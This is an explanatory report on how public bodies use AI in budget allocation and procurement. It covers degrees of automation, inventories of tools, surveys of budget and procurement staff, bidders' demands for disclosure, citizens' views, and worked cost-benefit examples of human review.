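# Automating budget allocation and public contract decisions: what people want from AI in procurement and where human approval stays

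## How public money becomes a contract, and what can be automated

Public procurement is the purchase of goods, services and building works by public bodies. It follows budget allocation, the division of a fixed sum among departments, programmes or projects. For example, a city council first decides how much its facilities department may spend in a year, and the department then uses that money to buy cleaning, repairs and heating. Public bodies have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast spending, draft requests to suppliers, read the replies and look for fraud. Some officials would also like AI to help make the decisions, or to make them itself.

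Public procurement comes to about 13% of GDP in the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), most of them rich, according to the OECD's *AI in public procurement*. A more exact OECD figure for 2023 is 12.7%, or 29.9% of all government spending. Cities, regions and other bodies below the national level did 62.5% of the buying, so a typical purchase is more like a municipal cleaning contract than a major military order.

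### One purchase, step by step

An imaginary city wants its offices cleaned for two years and expects to pay 500,000 euros. The elected council adopts the annual budget and divides it among departments. The head of facilities is then the budget holder, the official who may commit the department's money and is responsible for staying within its budget. At this stage, software mostly helps people review past spending. *Artificial Intelligence in Public Procurement for Integrity and Efficiency*, a presentation by Magina, the head of the OECD's procurement division, gives the example of machine learning that sorts spending records into standard categories. With its records sorted, the city can see what it already pays to clean each building.

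Once the budget holder confirms the need and the money, the city acts as the contracting authority, the public body that buys and signs. Its procurement office publishes a request for bids, which are suppliers' offers (also called tenders or proposals). The request sets out the award criteria, the standards and weights the city must use to judge every bid. If the city gives 60 points for price and 40 for quality, those weights are a policy choice, because they determine how much extra the city will pay for better cleaning.

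AI can already draft much of this document. Tempe, Arizona, has piloted a tool that generates descriptions of the work, evaluation criteria and questions for bidders, according to *AI in public procurement* (July 2026), an inventory by the Open Contracting Partnership, a nonprofit that promotes openness in public buying. South Korea has a system that drafts requests from past ones and checks them against the regulations. It cut preparation time by 70%, according to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026). Published criteria bind everyone, so an official who approves a draft without reading it lets the tool influence the award before any bids arrive.

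Three companies bid. After the deadline, a group of officials called the evaluation board opens the bids, checks that each company is eligible and scores the quality of each offer. Suppose the cheapest bid gets all 60 points for price, and every other bid gets 60 times the lowest price divided by its own price.

| Company | Price (euros) | Price points | Quality points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
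| A | 440,000 | 60.0 | 28 | 88.0 |
| B | 470,000 | 56.2 | 35 | 91.2 |
| C | 495,000 | 53.3 | 36 | 89.3 |

Company B wins. A spreadsheet can fill in the price column without judgement, but the scores in the quality column depend on how someone reads a cleaning plan. Four more quality points would have won company A the contract.

The board reports to the deciding official, who has the legal power to choose the winner. US federal buyers call this person the source selection authority. The official gives final approval, which means that a named person makes the award binding, usually by signing it. The city then tells the losers why they lost. A company that thinks the city broke its own rules can file a bid protest, a formal challenge before a review body or a court. Bidders can find where to file in the contract notice. For example, one notice on TED (2026), the European Union's online journal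 of public tenders, lists Estonia's procurement review committee and links to a page on its deadlines.

After the contract is signed, the company starts cleaning, an official confirms that it did the work, and the finance office pays the invoices. Auditors check whether the city followed the rules and got what it paid for. Some also step in earlier. Portugal's Court of Auditors, according to the OECD, reviews procurement before, during and after the purchase. Automation of payments is long-standing and routine. Palkeet, the Finnish government's shared finance and personnel office, runs one bot that checks incoming invoices for format and missing data, and another that adds a supplier to the register once a contract is signed.

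### The same purchase under four degrees of automation

Between a spreadsheet and a machine that awards contracts there is a lot of room, and four terms mark it out.

*Decision support* supplies information or analysis and leaves the choice open. For the cleaning contract, a tool might list the three prices side by side, show what the city paid per square metre last time, and find the pages on staff training in each bid. The board still gives every quality mark.

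A *recommendation* consists of a preferred option, such as company B with 91.2 points, and the reasons for it. The board and the deciding official can accept or reject it, and they still have to write up and issue the decision themselves.

Under *semi-automation*, the system prepares the decision, which takes effect once a person approves it. The scores, the evaluation report, the letters to companies A and C, and the contract naming company B are ready, and the deciding official sends them out by pressing a button. The official has the same legal power as under a recommendation, but agreeing now takes a second, while disagreeing means reopening the file and redoing part of the work.

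*Full automation* means that the decision takes effect without a person reviewing the individual case. The deadline passes, the system scores the bids, and company B receives a contract. People still chose the weights, the formula and the conditions for taking part, but they did so for all purchases of this type and before they knew who would bid. The law may well prevent full automation for a contract of this size. It is easier to imagine for an order of soap from a catalogue with prices the city has already agreed.

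These degrees of automation apply to individual steps, so a single purchase can mix them. The city could fully automate the price scoring, use decision support to score quality, and require an official to sign off on the award. A claim that a government "uses AI to award contracts" is therefore vague without the step and the degree of automation.

### Rules, statistical models and language models

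The degree of automation describes how much power a tool has. How the tool produces its output is a separate question, and here too people use one word for several methods.

A fixed rule is an instruction written in advance, such as excluding any bid without a tax certificate, or giving each bid 60 points multiplied by the lowest price and divided by its own price. The same input always gives the same output, and a losing bidder can redo the calculation by hand. Under the OECD's definition, which Magina reproduces, an AI system infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A plain scoring formula does not infer anything, although sellers and newspapers often call it AI.

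A statistical model gets its settings from past data. Trained on thousands of old cleaning contracts, it could estimate that a job like the city's should cost about 465,000 euros and mark company A's offer as unusually low. It could not determine whether company A is efficient, desperate or mistaken. South Korea's competition authority uses such a model to score how likely it is that bidders for a tender have colluded, based on signs such as the number of bidders and the pattern of their prices. If a city's past awards favoured certain firms, a model trained on them can keep favouring those firms, and the OECD adds that it would do so faster and on a larger scale than an official who reads bids one at a time.

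Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large amounts of text to produce likely continuations of the text they receive. They can summarise a 60-page cleaning plan, compare it with the request, or draft the letter to a losing bidder. Of these methods, only language models can do much with the quality column. They can also produce fluent statements that are false. Magina reports that Finland put a chatbot into its national procurement portal to help with questions about the rules, but its replies do not count as official advice because it sometimes gives wrong answers.

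Any of these methods can work at any degree of automation. For example, a language model may only look up a clause, while a fixed rule can disqualify a company.

Using AI to buy, where a tool helps the city choose a cleaner, is different from buying AI, where the city purchases an AI product through the same steps as any other purchase. A city does both when it buys a tool to score its bids. ChileCompra, Chile's central purchasing body, works on both. It runs language models over procurement data to look for irregularities, and it issues standard bidding templates for public bodies that want to buy AI. Guidance on the two often carries similar titles. The Open Contracting Partnership has a separate guide called *Buying AI*, which Procurement Magazine's *An 'Expensive Failure'* describes. The OECD's count of 21 of 36 countries with central support for AI procurement refers to help with buying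 AI.

### How far practice has gone

The OECD cites a 2023 mapping of the AI functions that 33 procurement software firms advertised on their websites. Of the solutions mapped, 54% supported planning before the request for bids, 31% tendering, 4% the supply stage that follows, and 11% the whole cycle. These shares are out of date, because the mapping predates most products built on language models. Advertised functions are also weak evidence of what public buyers actually used.

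Newer OECD figures cover government as a whole. In 2025, 31 of 36 OECD countries used AI in internal processes, up from 23 of 33 in 2023. Only 13 used it in policymaking and 12 in oversight. A country with one tool counts the same as a country with fifty, so it is hard to tell from these figures how much each country uses AI. Only 10 of the 36 had measured any effect of their AI tools. The OECD describes the use of AI in procurement as fairly immature.

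The Open Contracting Partnership lists 37 uses of AI in procurement and groups them by purpose. To see more clearly who makes the decisions, we sorted them instead by the strongest effect each entry describes. In 32 the AI provides information, in four it recommends a choice, and in one it makes a clerical decision.

| Degree | What the tools do | Uses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Flag signs of fraud, collusion or other risk | 10 | Brazil's Alice, which sends alerts to auditors |
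| Inform | Extract, classify or copy data | 8 | Ukraine's Prozorro, which predicts an item's product code |
| Inform | Answer questions | 5 | North Carolina's chatbot for state buyers |
| Inform | Compare prices | 3 | The Dominican Republic's reference prices |
| Inform | Check documents against rules | 3 | A US federal check for accessibility requirements |
| Inform | Draft or condense text | 3 | Tempe's drafting tool |
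| Recommend | Match suppliers with tenders | 3 | The US Department of Defense's matching for small businesses |
| Recommend | Score suppliers for an award | 1 | South Africa's supplier scoring (unconfirmed) |
| Decide | Carry out clerical steps | 1 | Palkeet's bots in Finland |
| Decide | Divide a budget or award a contract | 0 | |

Some of these placements are debatable. If drafting award criteria counts as recommending, Tempe moves and there are five recommending tools instead of four. Hansel, Finland's central purchasing agency, is listed among the data tools, but in 2023 it also launched a pilot to process companies' requests to join a purchasing scheme, which comes close to deciding who may bid. Still, no reasonable sorting would put anything in the bottom row. Three of the four recommending tools help suppliers find tenders that might suit them and don't help buyers choose a supplier.

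The largest group is for detecting problems. This fits a 2024 OECD survey, reported by Procurement Magazine (2025), in which 23 of 35 countries mainly used digital tools of all kinds for transparency, control and oversight. South Korea's collusion detector led to fines worth nearly 40 times its maintenance costs over seven years, according to the Open Contracting Partnership. Magina's table of AI tasks along the procurement cycle has the same gap in the middle. For the tendering phase, it lists virtual assistants that answer bidders' routine questions but nothing for scoring bids.

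The inventory is a selection of examples from the Partnership's staff and contacts, so a tool missing from it may still exist. Several entries are pilots, and one, a chatbot in El Paso, Texas, no longer runs. The sourcing is also uneven. According to Estonia's entry, a chatbot called Jüri resolves 83% of routine questions from buyers and suppliers, and the government deliberately excluded automated decisions from it. The entry's only reference is to ResearchGate, a site where academics post papers, so the 83% figure needs confirmation from an official Estonian source before anyone relies on it.

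South Africa's entry matters more because it is the only one about who should win a contract. According to the entry, the National Treasury uses AI to score suppliers, including on Black economic empowerment, the policy of favouring firms that advance groups excluded under apartheid. Again, the only reference is to ResearchGate, and official documents from June 2026 do not support the claim. *GTAC E-Procurement Prototype* (Gobozi, 2026) describes a system built by the government's technical advisory centre. Its functions include "automated evaluation scoring, including approvals", but the slides do not mention AI. A scope overview for a national e-procurement system (National Treasury, 2026) lists evaluation and adjudication as one capability area in a conceptual diagram, also without mentioning AI. In September 2026, the South African procurement lawyers Tucker and Molapi (2026) wrote in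 *When the hare of technology outpaces the tortoise of the law* that AI in bid evaluation "would raise questions" of fairness and accountability. All their examples of working systems came from abroad.

The inventory entry may loosely describe as AI some software that only adds up points. South African law already sets a formula for scoring bids, with 80 points for price and 20 for empowerment on purchases up to 50 million rand and a 90/10 split above that, according to Engineering News' *Treasury releases new public procurement rules after tender suspension imbroglio*. Unless the Treasury confirms the entry, it is safest to assume that no AI tool in the inventory scores suppliers for an award.

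Automation without AI has gone further in one South African province. *Combating tender fraud* (Khanyile, 2026) reports that KwaZulu-Natal piloted an e-procurement system in three departments from 2025 and planned a full launch for April 2026. According to the province's finance minister, Francois Rodgers, the system first applies mandatory disqualification rules, then scores the remaining bids by the published method and recommends a preferred bidder with reasons. As he describes it, the scoring could be done with fixed rules alone. Rodgers also said that the system will not reject any supplier, which is hard to reconcile with the disqualification rules, since a company removed before scoring cannot win the contract. Officials need authorisation and a recorded reason to depart from the automated process, and a person must still authorise payments. Formally, the system only recommends a bidder,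 but the extra work required of an official who disagrees pushes it towards semi-automation.

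## What officials, bidders and citizens want from AI

Few of the officials researchers have interviewed want a tool as strong as KwaZulu-Natal's. In Germany, Sweden and Turkey, people who prepare budgets or buy for the government mostly want help reading, checking and finding information, and expect to make the choice themselves. Bidders want to know whether an AI tool read their offer and whether a person checked its output. Citizens accept AI that works alongside politicians more readily than AI that replaces them.

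Most of the studies are small, and many participants gave opinions on tools they had never used. Their answers are good evidence of which parts of the work cause trouble, but weaker evidence of how they would behave once they had the tools.

### Budget staff in Germany

Dhungel, Watermann and colleagues at the University of Lübeck have done the most detailed work on budget officials. In *AI-Driven Decision Support for Public Budgeting* (2026), they looked for places where AI could help German states and municipalities prepare their budgets. Staff had too much information to deal with, struggled to communicate with everyone involved, and had to make last-minute changes. The researchers explored several remedies, including large language models, communication tools and anomaly detection, which flags figures that look unusual. Anomaly detection got the best response, so they built a prototype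 of it.

*Using Machine Learning for Anomaly Detection in German Public Budgeting Data* (2024), an earlier paper on the same idea, describes two workshops, eight interviews and a nationwide survey with 69 respondents. The participants included people who draft a department's budget, central staff who check the drafts, and state auditors. One of the four researchers works for MACH AG, which sells software to public bodies, so there may have been a commercial interest in finding a use for such a tool.

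The size of the budgets makes the overload plausible. Germany's federal budget for 2023 ran to 3,214 pages, and Schleswig-Holstein's 2022 state budget of about 14 billion euros had more than 6,000 separate items. Staff have to check these figures under time pressure. They told the researchers that they look at both the absolute and the percentage change from the year before, a comparison that software can make for every line.

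To see what a tool would find, the researchers took the part of Schleswig-Holstein's budget that covers information technology. It had 148 items, but only 26 had a value in every year from 2012 to 2021. They kept the items with at least seven years of continuous values and removed two extreme ones, which left 46. For each item they calculated the gap between planned and actual spending and the change from one and two years earlier. They then ran three standard methods:

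- An *isolation forest* splits the data again and again. An unusual value ends up alone after only a few splits.
- The *local outlier factor* measures how close a value is to its nearest neighbours, compared with how close those neighbours are to theirs.
- A *one-class support vector machine* draws a boundary around most of the data and flags whatever lies outside it.

The isolation forest flagged 13 values, the local outlier factor 20 and the support vector machine 25. The three methods had only one flagged value in common, for one item in one year. A budget office would therefore get a very different list of figures to check depending on which method its supplier chose.

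The researchers also ran the methods on individual items, with about ten years of data each. For business travel, all three methods flagged 2020 and 2021. The pandemic explained the drop in 2020. For 2021, the state had planned to spend more on travel while the pandemic was still going on, which the researchers thought was dubious. For smartphones, two methods flagged 2020 and two flagged 2021, but these were false alarms, because the government had deliberately paid for more remote working in those years. For rented machinery and vehicles, no method flagged 2017, even though a chart showed actual spending far over the budgeted amount.

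Nobody could calculate an accuracy rate from this, because nobody had marked which of the old figures were real errors. It is hard to see how anyone could mark them from the numbers alone, since a typing mistake and a political decision look the same in a spreadsheet. Some interviewees said officials occasionally move spending between items as a political strategy, which makes the spending harder to follow. A tool that flagged such a move would draw attention to a colleague's choice. Staff may have liked anomaly detection partly because it leaves them to decide whether a figure is wrong and what to do about it.

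In 2024, Dhungel and colleagues thought widespread use was not feasible in Germany. Many budgets were available only as PDFs, Aachen's published data covered two years, and one municipality still prepared its budget with pen and paper. Today's language models can extract tables from PDFs, so that format is less of an obstacle. But they cannot supply years of data or reasons that nobody recorded. The 2026 paper still lists data availability and links to existing systems as major problems.

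An earlier Lübeck prototype had the broader aim of giving people the information they need while they prepare a budget. In *How to Design User-Centered Decision Support Systems in Public Budgeting?*, Tasche, Dhungel and Heine (2022) let participants try it in an online survey. Most expected it to improve decisions, but they had only clicked through a demonstration, without a real deadline or a minister waiting for the result.

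### Budget offices elsewhere

Officials outside Germany also want help with checking. *Outlier detection*, a project page from the European Institute of Public Administration (EIPA), describes a government department that reviews the budgets and financial reports of 203 municipalities by hand. The review takes eight people four months, or a little over three working days of one person's time for each municipality. The department wants a tool that flags unusual figures so that its staff can spend less time on ordinary ones.

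Officials in Istanbul mainly lacked data. In *A Decision Support System (Dss-M) for Municipal Budget and Investment Program Planning*, Özgül and Susam (2025) interviewed 18 officials, most of them directors, from the metropolitan municipality and four district municipalities with budgets of different sizes. They asked about decision support systems in general, with or without AI. Half of the officials worked in units that had such a system, and seven of the other nine thought one would be useful. But the researcher had just explained what these systems do, and saying yes committed the officials to nothing, so their answers show goodwill more than demand.

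The officials who already had a system gave more useful answers. One said it had helped a newly elected mayor who did not know the area. Another described an information centre that hardly anyone visited. The district's survey data showed that many disabled people lived nearby and travelled elsewhere for rehabilitation, so the district began turning the building into a disability centre. In both cases, officials learned of a need from the system and decided what to pay for.

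A third official gave an example of what such data can miss. An adviser to a district mayor had planned a kindergarten using existing statistics. When officials went to the neighbourhood, residents said they also wanted a park and an earthquake assembly area. The adviser concluded that these systems have to work together with public consultation.

Officials also complained that other authorities would not share data. Ministries cited the law on personal data, so staff in one district had to ask residents to show them their online government accounts. Money and skills also varied between municipalities. A director at the metropolitan municipality said the unit had 30 staff, more than half of them industrial engineers, which a small district could not match. The districts that most need help with analysis may be the least able to set up a tool that provides it.

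*Understanding Government's AI Readiness in Public Financial Management* (Sirait, Zuiderwijk and Janssen, 2025) studies AI for Financial Advisors (AIFA), an Indonesian finance ministry system that handles data from 546 local governments with different accounting systems. AIFA sorts their accounts into standard categories, identifies values far outside the usual range, and forecasts income and spending. It is also meant to advise on spending priorities. The ministry transfers money to regional governments every month. If AIFA flags a government's data as anomalous or invalid, the ministry delays the transfer as a punishment.

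Sirait and colleagues found strong acceptance of AIFA because it met a real need. But only one of their seven interviewees worked for a regional government, the level of government that has to wait for its money. AIFA was 95 to 96% accurate, but users still had to validate data by hand because the sources were incompatible. A false alarm gives a ministry an extra file to check, but it could also delay a transfer to a region. A survey of the regions would therefore test acceptance better than more interviews at the ministry.

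### Procurement staff in Sweden, Britain and the United States

Procurement staff want help at different points in the process, but their requests are similarly modest. Andersson, Arbin and Rosenqvist (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Public Procurement*, interviewed 18 people between June and December 2022, mostly before ChatGPT came out. They looked for authorities at the forefront of procurement, so the rest of Swedish government was probably less advanced. Even in this group, few organisations used AI. The paper gives the number as two of ten in one passage and one of ten in another.

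The most popular use was checking documents. One manager already had a tool that compares a draft contract with best practice and the law, and highlights missing or unusual passages within minutes. People in six other organisations could see a use for something similar. A procurement manager imagined comparing a finished request for bids with 180,000 court judgments, more than anyone has time to read, and getting a probability that the request was lawful, such as 96%. The manager described this as a good decision support system, so even a very high probability was meant to inform a person's decision.

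Interviewees in six organisations also wanted to use AI after a contract is signed, to check whether suppliers were charging the agreed prices, paying their employer fees and keeping their environmental promises. One manager said there was no time for contract management. This use deserves more attention, because a city can lose the benefit of a careful competition if nobody checks the work, and a tool can warn of missed obligations without deciding who wins a contract.

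Some buyers wanted help finding new suppliers or avoiding criminal ones before they published a request. Andersson and colleagues list support for choosing suppliers among the possible uses, but none of the managers they quote asks for a machine to make the choice. All the respondents said they lacked resources, and people in five of the ten organisations mentioned strict IT security as an obstacle. Rules against sharing information between authorities were another obstacle, as in Istanbul.

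The researchers later discussed and checked the findings with the interviewees in a workshop. The resulting article, *Assessing the value of artificial intelligence (AI) in governmental public procurement* (2025), still lists better daily operations, some efficiency gains and better monitoring as the main perceived benefits. The workshop makes it less likely that the researchers misunderstood people, but it could not show whether views changed after language models became common, because it covered the same interviews.

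*Event round-up* (2025), published by the technology trade association techUK, reports what one official from the UK Ministry of Defence and one from the Home Office told suppliers at a panel in November 2025. Both said clearly that their organisations did not use AI to fully evaluate bids, and that people remain accountable for decisions. The Ministry of Defence was willing to automate paperwork. For contracts under £10 million, it had a tool that extracts performance targets and service levels and drafts a plan for managing the contract. This work used to take eight hours and now takes ten minutes on average.

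Because of the word "fully", a ministry could truthfully give the same answer while using AI to summarise every bid, suggest strengths and weaknesses and draft the report. The panel also discussed why officials hesitate to use AI. People expect it to be right every time, which they do not expect of colleagues, and they worry about legal challenges if a tool sifts bids without oversight.

US buyers have similar reasons for wanting help. Tillipman, writing for the Yale Journal on Regulation, cites tedious tasks and severe capacity shortages in federal procurement. The OECD also lists workforce constraints among the reasons for using AI in public buying. George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* (2026) says tools could, for example, help an evaluation board find missing requirements, compare bids with the request and flag inconsistencies. It adds that choosing a supplier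 involves more than processing documents.

### Why some officials want more than information

The requests differ in how much of the decision they would hand over, and the reasons differ with them.

| Request | Who wants it | Degree | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag unusual figures in a budget | German budget staff | Inform | Too many figures to check |
| Show what a neighbourhood needs | Istanbul officials | Inform | Missing data |
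| Check a request for bids against court rulings | Swedish buyers | Inform | Fear of legal mistakes |
| Check that suppliers keep their promises | Swedish buyers | Inform | Lack of staff time |
| Advise on regional spending priorities | Indonesia's finance ministry | Recommend | Hundreds of governments to oversee |
| Score bids and propose a winner | KwaZulu-Natal's finance minister | Recommend | Tender fraud |
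| Delay a transfer when data fails a check | Indonesia's finance ministry | Automate, or close to it | Unreliable data from regions |

People who have too much to read ask for information, because a shorter list of things to check solves much of their problem. Those who distrust someone else's decisions need a stronger tool, such as a published score and a duty to explain any departure from it. That might hinder an official who wants to favour a friend's company, while a summary of the bids would not. In these cases the stronger requests come from a minister and a finance ministry, who oversee other people's decisions, and not from the people whose discretion would shrink.

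Distrust also arises in ordinary budgeting, even when no crime is involved. Departments often ask for more than they expect to need, a habit researchers call budgetary slack. Santschi, Grau and colleagues trained a model on open data from Swiss financial authorities, and in preliminary results it predicted public accounts better than human experts did. They then found in an experiment that giving people the model's forecasts when they made budgeting decisions could reduce slack. A finance department would have an independent forecast to help it check requests for padding. But the forecast could hurt a department with a good reason to ask for more, such as a new duty not yet reflected in its past spending.

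Fear of blame can make officials want AI or avoid it. A Swedish buyer would like to see a high probability that a request is lawful before publishing it, and that number would be useful if someone later complained. British officials worry that using AI will itself cause complaints. Both positions make sense for someone who has to sign, because a check that finds mistakes protects the signer, while a decision the signer cannot explain exposes them to blame.

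Consistency is another attraction, because a tool can compare every contract with the same standard clauses. Some on the British panel hoped that AI could be more objective than people, but that hope needs evidence from actual bids. In the Lübeck test, three reasonable methods produced three different lists from the same budget, so somebody still has to choose a method even though each one is consistent with itself.

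### How much weight managers would give a machine

Haesevoets and colleagues (2021), in *Human-machine collaboration in managerial decision making*, asked managers about decisions in which people and machines had different shares of the say. The managers wanted people to have the majority but did not want to exclude machines. Their acceptance rose as the human share grew to about 70%, but increasing it further made little difference.

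An AI tool that contributes 30% of the quality score can change who wins a close competition. In the cleaning contract, the board gave company A 28 quality points out of 40 and company B 35. Suppose an AI tool gives A the full 40 and B only 30, and the city weights the board's scores at 70% and the tool's at 30%. A's quality score rises to 31.6 and B's falls to 33.5. With the price points added, A has 91.6 and B has 89.7. If the tool agrees with the board about company C, C stays at 89.3, so A wins a contract that the board alone would have given to B.

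Managers who approve of a 70/30 split in a survey may not have such a case in mind. The study surveyed managers in general, so it would be useful to repeat it with people who sign public contracts and can face a bid protest. In practice, few officials would see a percentage. They would see a ranked list or a draft report, and its influence would depend on how often they changed it.

Officials who say they want to make every judgement themselves may mean it and still accept an AI tool's draft when they are busy. Tillipman warns that advisory systems can shape the analysis behind an award even if a person formally makes the decision. Interviews cannot establish how often this happens. A city would learn more from records of how often its officials edit or reject a tool's output, and from tests of whether they notice errors.

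### What bidders want

Bidders care less about saving officials' time than about having somebody properly read an offer that took them weeks to prepare. On 27 October 2026, Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* reported that industry and legal experts had called for standards on AI in US federal procurement. The FAR Council oversees the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal buying. The regulation has no specific rule on how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids.

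The government is also rewriting that whole rulebook. In comments on the proposed rules, industry associations, contractors and lawyers objected to having only 30 days to respond, according to the National Law Review. They also made recommendations on many subjects, including protest procedures and transparency. Both matter for AI because a company can challenge a tool only if it knows about the tool and has somewhere to complain.

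The lawyers most often ask for disclosure. In Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army's use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* (2026), the procurement lawyer Alan Chvotkin says agencies should state in the request for bids whether they will use AI and where. He distinguishes between checking that a bid is complete and evaluating its quality. A bidder might not mind software that looks for a missing form, but might write a different proposal if software would judge the technical plan.

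Bidders also want proof of human review. TRAX International, which filed the lawsuit in that report, lost a $450 million Army contract and alleges that an AI tool invented a weakness in its bid. The Army said that the deciding official had not used AI but, according to TRAX, refused to say whether the evaluation board had. This omission is serious for a bidder because the deciding official may simply adopt the board's findings. Another lawyer, Ira Rushing, told the Federal News Network that agencies now have to prove that a person meaningfully reviewed whatever the AI produced.

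A promise of human review is hard to check if the agency doesn't keep the AI tool's records. In *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* (2026), the law firm Burr & Forman discusses a request for bids under which the tool's report data would not be saved, and asks how a losing bidder could then challenge the tool's first assessment. In a protest decided in January 2026, the company Salient CRGT argued that the agency had relied on AI instead of its own evaluators, but dropped the argument, apparently because it did not have enough information to support it.

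Agencies may not know about some of their evaluators' AI use. National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026) describes evaluators who use chatbots without official approval to summarise bids or draft findings. It advises companies to look for signs of AI in debriefings, the explanations that agencies give bidders after an award. If unapproved use is common, a disclosure rule that covers only approved tools will miss part of what worries bidders.

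These requests come mostly from lawyers who represent contractors, and losing bidders have an interest in new grounds for protest. The requests can still be reasonable, because a clear record also helps winners defend the award. But lawyers' comments cannot show how many companies would accept AI evaluation in return for a faster decision. That would take a survey of both small and large companies, because a small cleaning company that bids often and never sues might value speed more than a large defence contractor does.

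Bidders also use AI themselves, and suppliers at the British panel were concerned about how evaluators would treat AI-written bids. The officials answered that honest use should not be punished, and compared it to hiring an outside bid writer. A generic or inaccurate answer would still score badly on its merits. techUK also reports that neither organisation uses supplier data to train models. For a company whose bid contains its prices and methods, that assurance may matter as much as who scores the bid.

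### What citizens accept

Citizens pay for public contracts and live with the results, but seldom take part in awarding them. Research on their views mostly concerns larger political decisions. In *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, Starke and Lünich (2020) ran an online experiment with 572 respondents, comparing EU decisions made by politicians alone, by AI alone, and by both together. Respondents judged how far citizens could take part in each arrangement and how good its process and results would be.

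Respondents saw decisions by politicians alone as the most open to citizen participation. They rated the process and results about the same when politicians worked with AI, and saw AI on its own as the least legitimate. Adding AI to politicians' decisions therefore did not have to damage confidence in the process, but it made the decisions seem less open to citizens. The Istanbul kindergarten shows why that openness can matter. Residents knew what they wanted, which the statistics did not show, and they could pass this on only because somebody asked.

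These results probably don't apply directly to a cleaning contract. EU decisions involve conflicts over values, which people elect politicians partly to settle, whereas evaluation boards are unelected. Citizens might be content for software to compare soap prices but still object if it decided which district gets a library.

Opinions also depend on which effects of AI people have in mind. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, treated AI as a form of delegation, in which the government hands over a task and may find it hard to understand, challenge or take back the decisions. In their survey experiment, which used examples from taxation, welfare and law enforcement, information about efficiency gains raised trust but reduced people's sense of control. When the description emphasized the risks of delegation, both fell sharply.

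A city could get majority support for an AI budget tool by asking residents only about savings, then lose it after the first decision that nobody could explain. A better survey question would describe a specific decision, the roles of the tool and the official, and how people could challenge the result. Even then, residents who approve of the tool in a survey might change their minds if it cut the budget of a service they use, such as the local swimming pool.

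## Choosing which decisions to automate

A city needs stronger safeguards for closing a swimming pool than for ordering the pool's soap. Closing the pool matters more, happens only once, and would be expensive to reverse. It also takes judgement, whereas anyone can check whether the right soap arrived. A city can sort its decisions by these properties before it looks at any AI product.

### Sorting the decisions

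The city should start by listing individual decisions rather than whole purchases. It can then ask how much room for judgement each decision leaves. A simple test is to have two experienced officials separately decide the same twenty old cases. If they often disagree, a tool has no agreed answer to reproduce, and automating the decision would turn one person's opinion into a rule.

The next consideration is whether a decision can be reversed. The city can send back the wrong soap, but it can rarely leave a two-year contract without paying to do so. It should also ask who would notice a mistake, and how soon. Cleaners notice the wrong soap when they open the box. Wrongly rejecting a bidder is much harder to notice, because the city never sees the work that company would have done.

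Value and volume then help determine how much checking is worthwhile. Here is how some decisions from the cleaning contract, and a few smaller ones, might come out:

| Decision | Room for judgement | Can the city undo it? | Who would notice an error? | Sensible arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder soap at an agreed price | Very little | Yes | The cleaners, within days | Automate and check a sample |
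| Check for a tax certificate | Little | Until the award | The bidder, if told the reason | Automate, but have a person confirm rejections |
| Calculate price points | None | Until the award | Any bidder with the figures | Automate |
| Score a cleaning plan | A lot | Until the award | Perhaps nobody | A person scores, with a tool to find passages |
| Award the 500,000-euro contract | Some | Only at a cost | Losing bidders | A person approves |
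| Reject a bid for suspected collusion | A lot | Rarely | The accused company | A tool flags, a person investigates |

### What a review costs and saves

The expected saving from a review is the share of decisions that are wrong, multiplied by the share of those errors a reviewer would catch and by the average cost of an error. Review saves money overall if it costs less than that.

Suppose a city makes 10,000 small purchases a year. Each review costs 40 euros, 2% of the purchases contain an error, each error costs 500 euros, and reviewers catch 60% of errors. The error and catch rates are the same for the city's one large contract, but a review costs 5,000 euros and an error costs 500,000.

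| | 10,000 small purchases | One large contract |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without review | 100,000 euros | 10,000 euros |
| Saved by review | 60,000 euros | 6,000 euros |
| Cost of review | 400,000 euros | 5,000 euros |
| Net result | 340,000 euros lost | 1,000 euros gained |

Checking every small purchase would not be worthwhile even if reviewers caught every error, because the checks would cost 400,000 euros and save 100,000. Full review would save money overall only if an error cost more than about 3,300 euros or if more than 13% of purchases were wrong.

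The gain from reviewing the large contract is narrow. It disappears if reviewers catch half the errors instead of 60%, and real reviewers may well catch fewer than half. An official who signs without reading adds almost no cost but catches no errors, so a high contract value justifies human approval only when the official reviews the contract carefully.

A detection tool can make reviewing small purchases worth the cost too. Suppose it flags 500 of the 10,000 purchases, and these include 100 of the 200 errors. A fifth of the flagged purchases are then wrong, well above the 13% needed to cover the cost of review. Reviewing them costs 20,000 euros and catches 60 errors, which saves 30,000 euros.

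### Repeated errors, fraud and fairness

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is more accurate for tired officials than for software. A rule that treats the price of a box as the price of a bottle will cause a bad purchase every time a supplier quotes by the box, whereas a person who makes the same mistake makes one bad purchase.

If one faulty rule causes all 200 errors, finding the first is worth far more than 500 euros, because the office can correct the rule and prevent the rest. This is the main reason to check a random sample. Reviewing one purchase in 50 throughout the year costs 8,000 euros. If the errors are unrelated, reviewers catch two or three and save about 1,200 euros. If the errors share a cause, the sample has a 91% chance of revealing it during the year. As long as the office corrects the rule as soon as a reviewer finds an error, the sample saves about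 62,000 euros on average, slightly more than a full review that corrects errors one by one.

Reviewing the first 200 purchases after launch also costs 8,000 euros, but it raises the average saving to about 90,000 euros because reviewers can catch faults before they do much damage. The city would still need some later checks, because a supplier might change its box sizes in June. A clean sample also doesn't rule out errors. If 2% of purchases were wrong, reviewers would find nothing in a sample of 200 about one time in eleven.

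Review also deters fraud, a benefit the calculation leaves out. If one purchase in 50 is reviewed and reviewers catch 60% of fraud, a single fraudulent purchase has a 1.2% chance of being discovered. Someone who makes 50 such purchases has a 45% chance of being caught at least once. Sampling therefore works better against habitual fraud than against one large theft, which is another reason to review large contracts individually. However, a value limit can tempt officials to split a large purchase into several that fall below it.

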